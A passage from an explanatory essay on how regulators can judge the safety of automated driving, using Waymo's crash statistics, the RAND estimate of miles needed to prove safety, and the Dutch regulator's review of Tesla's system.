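Waymo's public record is more informative about performance. In a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo staff, analysed 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. They compared Waymo's crashes with human crashes in the same cities, regardless of fault. They left out motorways and adjusted for the streets Waymo uses and for unreported human crashes. By this comparison, Waymo had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

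The company has an interest in the result, and the adjustments can be disputed. But only large errors in the adjustments could explain away an 85 per cent difference.

Deaths are too rare for the same comparison. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused about 0.7 deaths over Waymo's distance. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system is no worse than this average, a company needs

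3 ÷ (1.2 per 100 million miles) = 250 million miles

without a single death. (The 3 comes from the same formula as the reactor tests and the sampled comparisons of trees with networks.) Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a slightly lower death rate and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years.

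Even a system twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail this test. It would still average 1.5 fatal crashes in 250 million miles, and would have only a 22 per cent chance of having none. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is safer than average, it would need to drive about 1.6 billion miles.

RDW's figures for Tesla are much smaller. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW doesn't say what makes an incident relevant. The table uses an assumed human average of 5 deaths per billion kilometres, roughly the Dutch rate.

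| Distance | Deaths expected at the human average | Chance of no deaths at the human average | Chance of no deaths if the system is ten times as deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million km (European data before approval) | 0.009 | 99% | 91% |
| 24 million km (Dutch roads by mid-June) | 0.12 | 89% | 30% |
| 600 million km | 3 | 5% | Practically zero |

The clean record up to June is therefore almost no evidence about deaths. It is better evidence about minor crashes, which happen far more often, if RDW would have counted them. In late November RDW again said it had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). The record covers the car and its driver together, so it can't show how the network would do alone.

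Road regulators can still hope to learn more from such tests than aviation regulators can. At 30 miles per hour, the American road death rate is about 3.6 per 10 million hours of driving, some 360 times the rate aviation regulators allow for catastrophic failures of a single system. A big fleet can drive 250 million miles in a year or two, but no fleet of prototype aircraft will fly for billions of hours.

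### Whether good driving is enough

People who would accept performance evidence can cite the driving test, in which an examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and never asks how the learner's brain recognises a cyclist. A fleet of automated cars provides far more evidence, and the authority can withdraw an approval if the fleet's reported performance gets worse. Requiring an account of the network's reasoning might also keep a safer system off the road, since nobody can yet give a complete and faithful account of a large network. If Waymo's injury figures are roughly right, that delay would lead to avoidable deaths.

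A driving examiner can assume that a human learner who stops for a cyclist on a sunny morning will also recognise one who is pushing the bicycle or wearing a costume. A network may have learned to recognise cyclists by some feature that is usually present, such as a cycle lane, in which case its good record is little evidence that it will recognise them on streets without one.

Suppose such a fault kills one person per billion kilometres. A fleet that drives 24 million kilometres has about a 2 per cent chance of revealing it. If ten million cars later run the same software and each drives 12,000 kilometres a year, the fault would kill about 120 people annually.

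The system might still be safer overall than human drivers, who would kill about 600 people over the same distance at 5 deaths per billion kilometres. Crash statistics can eventually show whether a system causes fewer deaths than people do, but they are a poor way to find a particular fault before it kills someone. A low average death rate doesn't excuse a manufacturer that could have found and fixed the fault.

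Regulators could assess safety faster by counting near misses and hard braking, which happen far more often than deaths. This works if near misses become more frequent when deaths do. That is plausible for human drivers, because inattention causes both. But a network that doesn't detect a cyclist won't brake or swerve to avoid them, so the car may record nothing unusual before a collision or during a near miss.

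Software updates make the 600 million kilometres harder to collect, because the distance would have to come from a single version, or the manufacturer would need to argue that experience with an old version still counts for the new one. At the pace of the first ten weeks in the Netherlands, collecting that distance would take more than four years, and Tesla is unlikely to go that long without changing its software. RDW judged that November's changes would not harm the car's driving and left the approval document unchanged. That judgement was easy to make about a speed setting, but it would be much harder to make about a retrained network.

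As with the runway alert, even an incomplete explanation could suggest what to test. If an engineer found that the network relied on cycle lanes, the authority could ask for tests on streets without them after each update. The UN rules allow this, because an authority may demand more tests when it doubts a claim. But they don't require the manufacturer to look for such clues, so a reviewer who wants them has to know what to ask for.

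The data also have to reach someone who will examine them critically. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to report the distance driven along with crashes, and to state whether the system was outside its intended conditions or had help from a remote operator. In the Dutch case, RDW now has Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. Outside researchers can't check these reports, and Europe has no independent body that investigates such crashes, as ETSC has pointed out. If a driver takes over a second before an impact, perhaps only the manufacturer and the authority will ever learn what the network was about to do.
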